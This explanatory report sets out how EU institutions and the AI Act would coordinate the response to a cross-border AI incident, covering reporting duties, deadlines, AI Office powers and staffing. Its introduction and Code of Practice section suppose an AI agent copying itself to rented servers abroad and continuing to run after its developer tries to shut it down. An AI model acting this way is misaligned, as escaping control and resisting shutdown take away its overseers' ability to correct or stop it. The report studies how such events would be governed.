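# How the European Union would coordinate its response to a cross-border AI incident

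## Who is responsible when an AI incident crosses borders

National governments in the European Union are mainly responsible for responding to crises, and the Union's institutions coordinate and support them. The Union has arrangements for doing this in cyberattacks, disasters and political emergencies. Since 2024 it has also had the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), a general law on artificial intelligence that requires some companies to report serious incidents to regulators. Officials designed the crisis arrangements and the AI Act separately, but a cross-border AI incident could involve both.

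"Cross-border AI incident" is not a legal term, and it covers events that have little in common. One example would be a product failure, such as an update to a shared AI model that makes demand forecasts wrong on the same morning at electricity companies in three countries. Another would be the criminal use of a working product, such as a group setting AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to break into hospital networks, with the intrusions spreading from Portugal to Poland within a day. A third would be an agent acting outside its developer's control, copying itself to rented servers in two other countries and continuing to run after the developer has tried to shut it down. In this third case, it may be unclear for days whether anyone has been harmed.

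### National responsibility, Union support

The Council of the European Union's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), or Cyber Blueprint, gives the clearest account of who does what in a cyber incident. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, adopted it as a recommendation, so it is not binding. It leaves "primary responsibility" for response and repair with the affected member states. EU bodies are also involved because the effects can cross borders and disrupt the single market.

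This leaves much of the responsibility with national governments. Every member state has at least one authority for cyber crises and should have its own response plan. Each government decides what to tell its population. Coordination also depends a good deal on what governments choose to share, because a government may withhold information from the others if it thinks disclosure would damage its essential security interests. That right comes from Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) and is repeated in the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1993* (2018), the legal act on political crisis coordination.

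Political coordination has a different treaty basis from the AI Act and the Cyber Blueprint. The 2026 amendment of the AI Act is based on Article 114 TFEU, which lets the Union harmonise national rules for the sake of the single market. The Cyber Blueprint is based on the same article and on Article 292, which contains the power to issue recommendations. Political coordination is based on Article 16 of the Treaty on European Union, which makes the Council a coordinating institution, and on the solidarity clause in Article 222 TFEU. That clause obliges member states to help one another after a terrorist attack or a disaster but lets each government choose how.

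### Three levels of response

Responders to a cyber incident work at three levels. The European Commission, the Union's executive, set out this scheme in 2017, and the Council kept it in 2025.

At the technical level, specialists look for the cause and try to stop the damage. Each member state has one or more computer security incident response teams, or CSIRTs, which exchange their findings through the CSIRTs network. CERT-EU, the team that serves the Union's own institutions, also belongs to the network.

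At the operational level, national cyber crisis authorities work out which services have stopped, how many countries are affected and what they should do together. They do this through EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, which links the technicians and the politicians. ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, runs the secretariat of both networks.

The Council is responsible at the political level and uses the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR). The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency leads the IPCR and calls the affected states and the EU institutions to a roundtable. Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the Union, normally oversees the process. The Commission and the European External Action Service, the Union's diplomatic service, write the Integrated Situational Awareness and Analysis (ISAA) reports on the situation.

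If an incident does physical damage, states can also request and send disaster assistance through the Union Civil Protection Mechanism (UCPM), which the Commission runs from its Emergency Response Coordination Centre (ERCC). ARGUS is the Commission's internal alert system for crises that involve several of its departments. Europol, the EU's police agency, helps national forces with cyberattacks of suspected criminal origin. Some sectors have their own crisis groups, including one for electricity and several for public health. The Council's list of sectoral mechanisms has "n/a" for digital infrastructure.

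It is hard to judge how well the levels would work together because there is a lack of past cases. Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti (2025), in *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management*, knew of no truly large-scale, pan-European cyber crisis. They also found it unclear how crisis management works at EU level, despite the new laws and bodies. The Council later adopted the Cyber Blueprint, which partly addresses this by giving EU-CyCLONe a year to draw diagrams of who informs whom and who decides.

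### The AI Act as product law

The AI Act comes from product regulation, which covers whether an AI system or model is safe to have on the market. Deciding who acts during an incident falls under crisis management, a different body of law.

A company's duties under the Act depend on its place in the supply chain. A provider develops an AI system or model and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer uses a system in its work. In the electricity example, one company provides the model, a software firm provides the forecasting system that runs on it, and the electricity companies are deployers. National regulators called market surveillance authorities check on these companies and can order them to correct or withdraw a system. Each member state names one of these authorities as its single point of contact, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur notes in its list of the Act's bodies.

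The AI Office, a part of the Commission, is the supervisor at Union level, and a panel of independent scientists advises it. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), extended the Office's remit to more AI systems. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* gives 2 August as the date the Office's new powers took effect.

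The final text of the Omnibus (Council of the European Union, 2026) gives the Office sole charge of AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying model. The Office also has sole charge of AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure, which stay with the national authorities even where one company made both the model and the system.

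Member states lead the response to a crisis, but the Union is the only supervisor of the most capable AI models. If one of these models failed in several countries, the officials with power under the AI Act to question its developer would be in Brussels, while those dealing with the effects would be in national capitals. The two groups also have no obvious reason to know each other. The Council's Cyber Blueprint includes the Commission in its list of relevant actors, but not the AI Office or the market surveillance authorities.

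They also work at different speeds. When a market surveillance authority suspects that a company under the AI Office's supervision has broken the Act, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. When a member state asks for help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of experts for cyber crises, the help should arrive within 24 hours. Four months may be reasonable for a compliance case, but it is too long for a hospital whose systems are down.

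### Who must report, and what

The Act's main reporting duties fall on the providers of high-risk AI systems and of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. High-risk systems are those used for purposes that the Act treats as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as running critical infrastructure, and those in certain products that other EU safety laws already cover. Models with systemic risk are those at or near the frontier of capability, whose failures could spread widely through the products that depend on them.

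Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) treats the two reporting duties separately. Providers of models with systemic risk report to the AI Office under Article 55(1)(c). Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk systems report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred, or to the AI Office if it has sole charge of the system. Deadlines for high-risk systems range from two to fifteen days.

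The duty for high-risk systems has little practical effect for now, because the Omnibus postponed the core rules on these systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products. The postponed provisions include the rule that determines which systems count as high-risk, so on a plain reading no AI system has that status in December 2026.

Both duties turn on the term "serious incident". In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the Act's definitions, point 49 describes it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four harms:

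- the death of a person, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption in the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The phrase "directly or indirectly" makes the definition broad enough to cover injuries that a wrong forecast could cause by leading to a power cut. The definition is otherwise narrow. The harm must have happened, so a runaway agent that has not yet hurt anyone or broken anything falls outside it. A disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, and it is unclear whether a blackout qualifies if engineers restore the power the same evening. The definition also refers to AI systems, although one of the two duties falls on the providers of models.

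The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't depend on how many countries are affected, so a single death in one town counts. A failure across ten countries counts only if it causes one of the four harms. The closest the Act comes to a cross-border test is a separate term, "widespread infringement", which broadly means an unlawful act that harms people's collective interests in at least two member states besides the one it came from, or in at least three at once. Providers of high-risk systems must report those too.

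### Incident, emergency and crisis

Cybersecurity officials use the word "incident" differently, to mean an event that compromises data or the services that network and information systems provide. A large-scale cybersecurity incident is one that exceeds a member state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two member states. Under the Cyber Blueprint, it becomes a cyber crisis if it escalates so far that the single market cannot function properly, or if it poses serious risks to public safety in several member states or the Union as a whole.

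The threshold for a crisis under EU law is high. In 2023 attackers got into more than twenty Danish energy companies through a firewall flaw for which an update already existed, and the national cybersecurity centre raised its threat level for the sector to "very high". Ruohonen and colleagues do not count even these attacks as a crisis.

Whether an event counts as a crisis under the IPCR is a political judgement. The 2018 decision defines a crisis as a situation whose impact is so wide, or whose political significance is so great, that it needs timely coordination at the Union's political level, so no technical failure is required. In April 2024, the Belgian presidency activated the IPCR in its lighter information-sharing mode over foreign interference in the European elections. The Council of the European Union's *The integrated political crisis response (IPCR)* reports that EU leaders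 had called a week earlier for cooperation against disinformation, including disinformation spread with AI.

The AI Act, the Cyber Blueprint and the IPCR decision do not define "emergency". In ordinary use, it means that people need immediate help on the ground, whatever the cause, which is roughly what civil protection provides. An event can therefore be a serious incident without being an emergency or a crisis, and the reverse is also possible. A discriminatory hiring system may cause a serious incident but no emergency, while a blackout is an emergency even before anyone knows that AI contributed to it. Whether either becomes a crisis depends on how far it spreads and how governments see it.

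Four of the sixteen crisis mechanisms and platforms in the Cyber Blueprint's annex are the most relevant to an AI incident: the Cybersecurity Reserve, the IPCR, the UCPM and ARGUS. The other relevant arrangements are the two cyber networks and the AI Act's two reporting duties.

| Mechanism | Legal basis | Who runs it | Who can start it | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | AI Office | The model's provider | Information for the supervisor |
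| Reports on high-risk systems | AI Act, Articles 73 and 75(1a) | Market surveillance authorities; AI Office for systems in its sole charge | The system's provider | Information for the supervisor, which can then order measures |
| CSIRTs network | Directive (EU) 2022/2555 | National CSIRTs, with ENISA as secretariat | The network itself | Technical findings and mutual assistance |
| EU-CyCLONe | Directive (EU) 2022/2555 | National cyber crisis authorities, with ENISA as secretariat | The network itself | Impact assessments, proposals for mitigation, briefings for the Council |
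| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Regulation (EU) 2025/38 | Commission, which can entrust the operation to ENISA | A member state, or CERT-EU for EU institutions | Experts who help with the response |
| IPCR | Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1993 | Council presidency | The presidency; for information sharing, also the Council's secretariat, the Commission and the diplomatic service jointly | Roundtables, ISAA reports, proposals for joint action |
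| UCPM | Decision No 1313/2013/EU | Commission, through the ERCC | A state that requests help | Disaster assistance from other states |
| ARGUS | Commission Communication (2005) 662 | Commission | Commission | Alerts and coordination among its departments |

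## Reports on general-purpose models to the AI Office

Few companies have to report incidents with general-purpose models to the AI Office, because the duty applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of the total computation. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's chapter on safety and security assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier. Their statement is published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

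The reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The AI Office could not enforce it until a year later.

### What Article 55 requires

Article 55(1)(c) requires a provider to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" the relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The report goes to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national competent authorities.

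The phrase "without undue delay" lets the deadline vary with the circumstances because it sets no fixed number of hours or days. But it also leaves room to argue afterwards about whether a company that waited a week had a good reason.

The Act does not make anyone responsible for deciding when a report to national authorities is "appropriate". The duty to report falls on the provider, so the provider has to judge first, and the AI Office can disagree later. *Recital 115*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, calls for providers to report to the European Commission "and national competent authorities", without qualification. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties, so a provider could probably defend a decision to tell only the AI Office. The Commission's draft guidance on incident reports does not settle this because it covers only high-risk systems.

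A Californian provider whose model fails in three member states could notify the authorities in all, some or none of them. Even a provider that notifies all three may not reach the people who handle crises, because "national competent authorities" in the Act means the regulators designated under the Act, which do not include CSIRTs or cyber crisis authorities.

It is also unclear how far the duty covers models still in testing. Recital 115 refers to incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, which suggests that the duty can apply before release. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that providers had to report the July 2026 incident between OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, but that the Act may not cover future ones.

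### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Under Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter, the deadline for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| Consequence | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 5 days |
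| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, even indirectly, which may be well after the harm. A suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" that the model was the cause is enough. The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances" but gives no examples.

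Suppose the faulty update in the electricity example spoils the demand forecasts on a Monday and causes a blackout. The software firm that built the forecasting system spends three days tracing the fault and tells the model's provider on Thursday. The provider's first report is due on Saturday, five days after the blackout.

The report could come even later. If engineers restored the power on Monday evening, the provider might argue that the disruption was not irreversible, so the two-day deadline would not apply. It would then have ten days if someone had died, or fifteen if the blackout had seriously injured people or damaged property. If the blackout had caused none of these harms, the provider might not have to report at all.

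Companies that sign the Code promise to look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also tell users and the firms that build on their models how to report problems to them or to the authorities. This should help them learn of incidents sooner, but the Code binds only its signatories. The software firm in the example has no deadline under the Code for telling the provider what it has found.

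The five-day category goes further than the Act's definition of a serious incident, which does not mention cybersecurity. The Code covers cases where a model's weights leave secure storage, whether an intruder takes them or the model itself moves them. An agent that copied itself to rented servers abroad could therefore be reportable before it hurt anyone.

A reluctant signatory could still argue that it need not report a harmless escape, because the Code's glossary says the Act's definitions prevail where the two differ, and the Act does not define such an escape as a serious incident. But the signatories have agreed to read the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Code's specific mention of escaping models would also be pointless if it covered only escapes that had already caused one of the four harms. The reading that requires a report therefore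 seems better, but a company deciding under pressure might choose the narrower one.

Near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not, have no separate reporting deadline. Providers include them in their reports only when they are part of a pattern connected with an incident that did happen.

### What the reports contain

The first report has seven items:

- when the incident started and ended;
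- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved;
- the material that shows the model's involvement;
- what the provider has done or intends to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

The provider answers to the best of its knowledge and records what it does not yet know. It can leave for later any related pattern found in monitoring and an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed.

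This list is sensible for understanding a failure but less suited to managing one. It has no separate item for the countries affected, other products that run on the same model, or whether the failure is still spreading. A full account of the harm would cover some of this, but a provider could fill in every item briefly and leave it out. The provider's recommendation may be the most useful part in an emergency, because the provider may be the only one who knows, for example, that customers should go back to last week's version of the model.

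Until an incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. It must then send a final report within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to address the related systemic risks. There is no deadline for resolving an incident.

Four weeks between updates is too long for officials handling a crisis, so they would have to ask the provider for news. A provider may also add similar incidents to its report on the first one if they occur within the reporting period. This could put the facts in one file when the same model update fails in several countries.

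The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission wanted the template to make reporting consistent and transparent.

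The law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that one would expect the form to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which implies that it lacks one. The firm also notes the Commission's assurance that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but says it "remains to be seen" whether this will hold in practice. A company that doubts the assurance has a reason to delay reporting until its lawyers are satisfied.

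### Providers outside the Code

The Code is voluntary. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed.

A provider that has not signed the Code still has to report without undue delay, but the deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days do not bind it. *Article 55* lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the Union has a harmonised technical standard. A provider that relies on neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. If it took longer to report than the Code allows signatories, the Office could ask why. Christoph notes that the Commission promises signatories more trust in its guidelines, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will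 have to answer in more detail.

Signing the Code doesn't make its deadlines legally binding. A signatory that reports a cyberattack on the ninth day has broken its commitment and lost the easiest way to show that it complied with the Act. But on a plain reading, to establish an infringement the AI Office would still have to show that the delay was "undue".

### What the AI Office can do with a report

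The Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, gain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under *Article 88*, a national market surveillance authority that needs help with its own work can ask the Commission to use these powers, but it cannot use them itself.

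If a provider's first report gives little detail, the European Commission's natural next step is to request more information. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask for the provider's documentation and anything else it needs to assess whether the provider has complied with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline for the answer. The Commission can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending it.

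These requests are meant for checking compliance, which limits their use in a crisis. Officials can ask how a company tested its update, but they would find it harder to justify asking for a list of the hospitals that use the model, even though a health ministry might need that list most.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) calls this the first enforcement test of the rules.

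If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk at Union level. In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission's access to a model may include its weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and may match or exceed what the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the evaluation. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

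These rights should help the Office and its outside evaluators get access to frontier models. Before August, they had struggled to access some of them, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

The Commission can then ask the provider to act. The European Commission's *Article 93* covers three kinds of request:

- to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain duties for providers of general-purpose models in general;
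- to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level;
- to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Article 93 lets the Commission request that companies comply with Articles 53 and 54, but not with Article 55, which contains the duty to report incidents. If a company reported late or not at all, the Commission would apparently have to rely on an information request or a fine instead. Oddly, a request to reduce a risk depends on an evaluation, while a request to withdraw a model only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

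The Office can learn of a risk without a company report, because its 60-member scientific panel can send it a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists such warnings among the panel's core tasks. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert needs the votes of a simple majority of members, or 31 if all seats are filled. The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the provider.

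The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the Commission to use its powers after an alert, once it has informed the AI Board, but does not oblige it to. An alert is probably most useful when experts notice a danger in a model before anything has gone wrong. During a fast incident, 31 experts would have to study the facts and vote before an alert could be issued.

### How fast these powers can work

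Article 91 sets no minimum period for answering an information request, so the Commission could in principle demand an answer within a day. However, the Commission's implementing regulation starts time periods on the working day after the event that triggers them. If the Office sent a request on Friday evening with a 24-hour deadline, the 24 hours would begin on Monday. A provider can also ask for more time, but the Commission can refuse. The working-day rule covers periods under the Act and the implementing regulation, so it probably doesn't extend the Code's two-day deadline.

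An evaluation would take longer. The Office has to consult the Board, for which Article 92 sets no deadline, and issue a decision specifying the technical means of access. If it wants outside experts, it must check their independence over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider may raise concerns about the choice. The Office can save some time by appointing members of the scientific panel directly, without a public call. Even then, testing a frontier model properly would probably take more than a few hours.

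Providers also have a right to be heard when an authority plans measures against them. Under the Act's recitals (Springlex, 2024), providers of general-purpose models have the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the Union's general law on market surveillance. That article gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases. Fines take longer, because the provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

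Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation gives the Commission the power best suited to an emergency. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. There is no waiting period, so the Commission could in theory act on the day it received a report.

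The Commission would still need a prima facie finding that the provider had infringed the Act. A model can fail badly without any infringement, and a first report may contain little about the cause. The Commission would have to make its finding while the provider's engineers were still looking for the technical fault.

Taking a model off the market could also make an incident worse. Electricity companies and hospitals that depended on the model would lose it at once, including those for which it was still working. The order might have little effect on an open-weight model, because people could still run the copies they had already downloaded to their own computers. The Next Web notes that open weights complicate enforcement.

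In the first hours of an incident, the provider can usually do more than the Office because it can undo an update or block an account without waiting for anyone else's decision. The Office's quickest option may be to telephone the company and ask it to do so. This requires no legal power, but someone in Brussels must be on duty and know whom to call.

### Staff and out-of-hours cover

Counts of the Office's staff vary. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the total at more than 125, when the safety unit had no head and the Office had no lead scientific adviser. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, later told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In July 2026,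 The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates frontier models. The difference may come from vacancies or different counting methods.

The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 people in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). The Commission expects them to gain about 40 posts during 2027, which would bring the total to around 110.

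Outside experts think the Office needs more staff. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter asked for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 in the whole team that implements the Act. They also wanted the Commission to pay technical staff more and hire them faster, as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute does. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. These estimates do not cover exactly the same teams, but the planned growth would fall short of both totals.

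Pour Demain also found the Office's projected budget inadequate, although Christoph does not give the amount. Five members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint about resources in a letter to the Commission on 18 May 2026. The Digital Omnibus has added to the Office's work.

It is not publicly known whether the AI Office has anyone on duty at night or at weekends. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a complaint tool, a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models, all for alleged breaches of the Act. It does not mention a duty officer or an emergency number.

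Keeping one desk staffed for all 168 hours of the week would take at least five people on ordinary working hours, or about one in eight of the safety unit. An on-call rota would take less staff time and might be enough, given how few providers there are. Without either, a report that a company sends on a Friday night, well within its two-day deadline, could go unread until Monday.

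## Reports on high-risk systems to national authorities

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national regulators. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but no system will count as high-risk before 2 December 2027, so nobody has to report under it yet. Companies may still have to report a failure under other laws, such as those on cybersecurity or medical devices.

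### In force with nothing to cover

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls the new timetable the amendment's most important practical change.

Article 73, in Chapter IX, falls under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) neither amends it nor lists it among the postponed provisions in the new version of Article 113, which sets the Act's starting dates. The legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the same date for all remaining provisions that the Omnibus did not postpone.

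However, Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which gives systems that status, is in the postponed Section 1. Annex III's list of sensitive uses takes effect only through Article 6, although providers can already check whether their systems are on it.

Article 111(2) leads to the same result. Apart from the ban on certain AI practices, the Act will apply to high-risk systems that are on the market before the new starting date only if their design changes significantly after that date. Article 73 therefore does not cover a system in use in December 2026, even if the objection about Annex III is correct.

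This exemption for older systems can cover units sold well after 2027. Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, a provider that sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline may continue to sell the same design without new obligations. For example, if an electricity company bought a forecasting system in 2029 from a product line launched in 2026, the provider would not have to report the system's failures under Article 73. Software rarely stays the same for three years, so whether a system keeps the exemption will often depend on whether an update, such as a switch to a newer AI model, counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

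### From the incident to the regulator

Suppose the blackout in the electricity example happens in 2029, and the forecasting system is a new product from 2028. The system might not count as high-risk. AI used in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a "safety component", and the Omnibus excludes systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency. A provider could describe demand forecasting in those terms. But a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, and a regulator could argue that a forecasting failure would endanger hospital patients who depend on electricity.

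If the system is high-risk, the electricity company must report first, because deployers usually notice a failure before providers do. Under Article 26(5) it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a consultation draft from September 2025, defines "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the electricity company takes over the provider's duties. Article 26 is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so the Omnibus postponed this part of the process too.

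The provider then reports to the market surveillance authority of the state where the incident occurred. The full sequence has these time limits:

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the provider about a serious incident | Deployer | Immediately (24 hours in the draft guidance) |
| Report a widespread infringement, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Provider | 2 days |
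| Report a death | Provider | 10 days |
| Report any other serious incident | Provider | 15 days |
| Take appropriate measures | Market surveillance authority | 7 days after receiving the report |
| Notify the Commission | National competent authority | Immediately |

The deadlines for providers are upper limits. A provider has to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. If someone has died, it has to report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

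It is not entirely clear when the 2-, 10- and 15-day deadlines start to run. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the deployer's knowledge always counted, the software firm could miss a deadline before anyone had told it about the blackout. It seems more likely that the deployer's knowledge counts only when the deployer has to report in the provider's place. The draft guidance mentions only the provider's knowledge when it sets out the three deadlines.

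The draft guidance limits the two-day deadline by making a widespread infringement reportable only if it is also a serious incident. This reading fits Article 73, which sets a faster deadline for such cases but does not require a separate report.

The draft's examples of an "irreversible" disruption of infrastructure include damage that requires rebuilding, contaminated water or soil, lost records that nobody can reconstruct, and a substation that would take years to replace. A blackout that engineers repair the same evening is unlike any of these. If the provider still cannot tell after two days whether the damage is irreversible, it should send an initial report anyway.

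Suppose a patient dies in the blackout on a Monday, and the electricity company tells the software firm on Tuesday. If the firm took the full ten days, it would report on Friday of the following week. The regulator would then have until the Friday after that, 18 days after the blackout, to take measures.

The provider must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance lists software updates, configuration changes and overwritten logs as possible examples. This requirement could make providers hesitate in an emergency, when the obvious remedy is to restore an earlier version. But the provider does not need the authorities' consent, so it could send them a short message, save the logs and make the change.

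The regulator has seven days to act, but companies usually have a right to ten working days to respond. A regulator that wanted to withdraw a system within a week would therefore have to rely on the exception for urgent cases, which should not be hard to justify after a blackout with casualties.

The regulator must notify the Commission whether or not it has acted. It does so under Article 20 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which uses the Union's rapid alert system for dangerous products. Article 73 does not require the Commission to do anything specific with the information. The draft guidance covers the Commission's role in only one unfinished line: "Inform/Establish other market authorities – Alert System".

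### When a system fails in several states

If a high-risk AI system causes a blackout in three countries, its provider must report the incident to regulators in all three. Each regulator has seven days to act and must notify the Commission. If the provider does not know where the incident occurred, the draft guidance treats the deployer's place of business as the location.

Unlike EU data protection law, the AI Act does not assign a lead national authority to cross-border cases. Regulators in different member states could therefore ask the same company the same questions and reach different conclusions. For example, one might order a system's withdrawal while another accepts a repair. Article 74(11) lets regulators and the Commission propose optional joint investigations of categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two member states, with the AI Office helping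 to coordinate them.

Article 79 describes how a national measure can spread to the rest of the Union:

1. A regulator with sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. There is no deadline for this.
2. If it finds a breach, it orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the breach extends beyond its own country, it informs the Commission and the other member states.
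3. If the company does not do enough, the regulator restricts or bans the system on its national market and notifies the Commission and the other states.
4. The Commission and the other regulators have three months to object. If none of them does, the measure counts as justified, and regulators elsewhere have to take suitable measures of their own.

Article 81 applies if there is an objection or if the Commission considers the measure contrary to EU law. The Commission consults the regulator and the company and decides within six months of the original notification. If it finds the measure justified, every member state has to restrict the system; otherwise, the first state has to lift its measure.

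Suppose the Portuguese regulator bans a system and notifies the other regulators on 1 March. They can object until 1 June, and the Commission has until 1 September to decide. During those six months the system could be illegal in Portugal and on sale in Spain. A government can still protect its own market, because its ban takes effect without waiting for the others, but the procedure is far too slow to coordinate a response across countries during an incident.

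The formal procedure matters mainly when a provider resists or governments disagree. A cooperative provider would make most of it unnecessary, because Article 79 requires the provider to correct every affected system it has supplied in the Union. The three regulators could also call each other on the first day.

Article 82 lets a national regulator order a company to remove the risk that a high-risk system presents, even if the system complies with the rules. The regulator therefore has more freedom to act than the AI Office has with general-purpose models, where interim measures require a prima facie finding of an infringement.

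The Omnibus did not change Articles 79 and 81. Regulators can already use Article 79 because it is not limited to high-risk systems, but while the high-risk rules are postponed, the breach would have to involve other rules, such as the ban on certain AI practices. For prohibited practices, the period for objections is cut from three months to 30 days, and the period for a decision from six months to 60 days.

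### Narrower duties under other laws

Many AI systems are part of products or services that already have their own incident reporting rules. To avoid some of the duplication, Article 73 of the Act requires providers in several sectors to report only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

| AI system | Other reporting law | What remains under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices and their safety components | Medical device regulations | Fundamental-rights breaches, reported to an authority each state chooses |
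| Critical infrastructure | Critical Entities Resilience Directive and the NIS2 cybersecurity directive | Fundamental-rights breaches, in the draft guidance's reading |
| Credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, if the provider is a financial entity | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Fundamental-rights breaches, in the draft guidance's reading |
| Lifts and toys | Product safety laws | All serious incidents, possibly reported twice |
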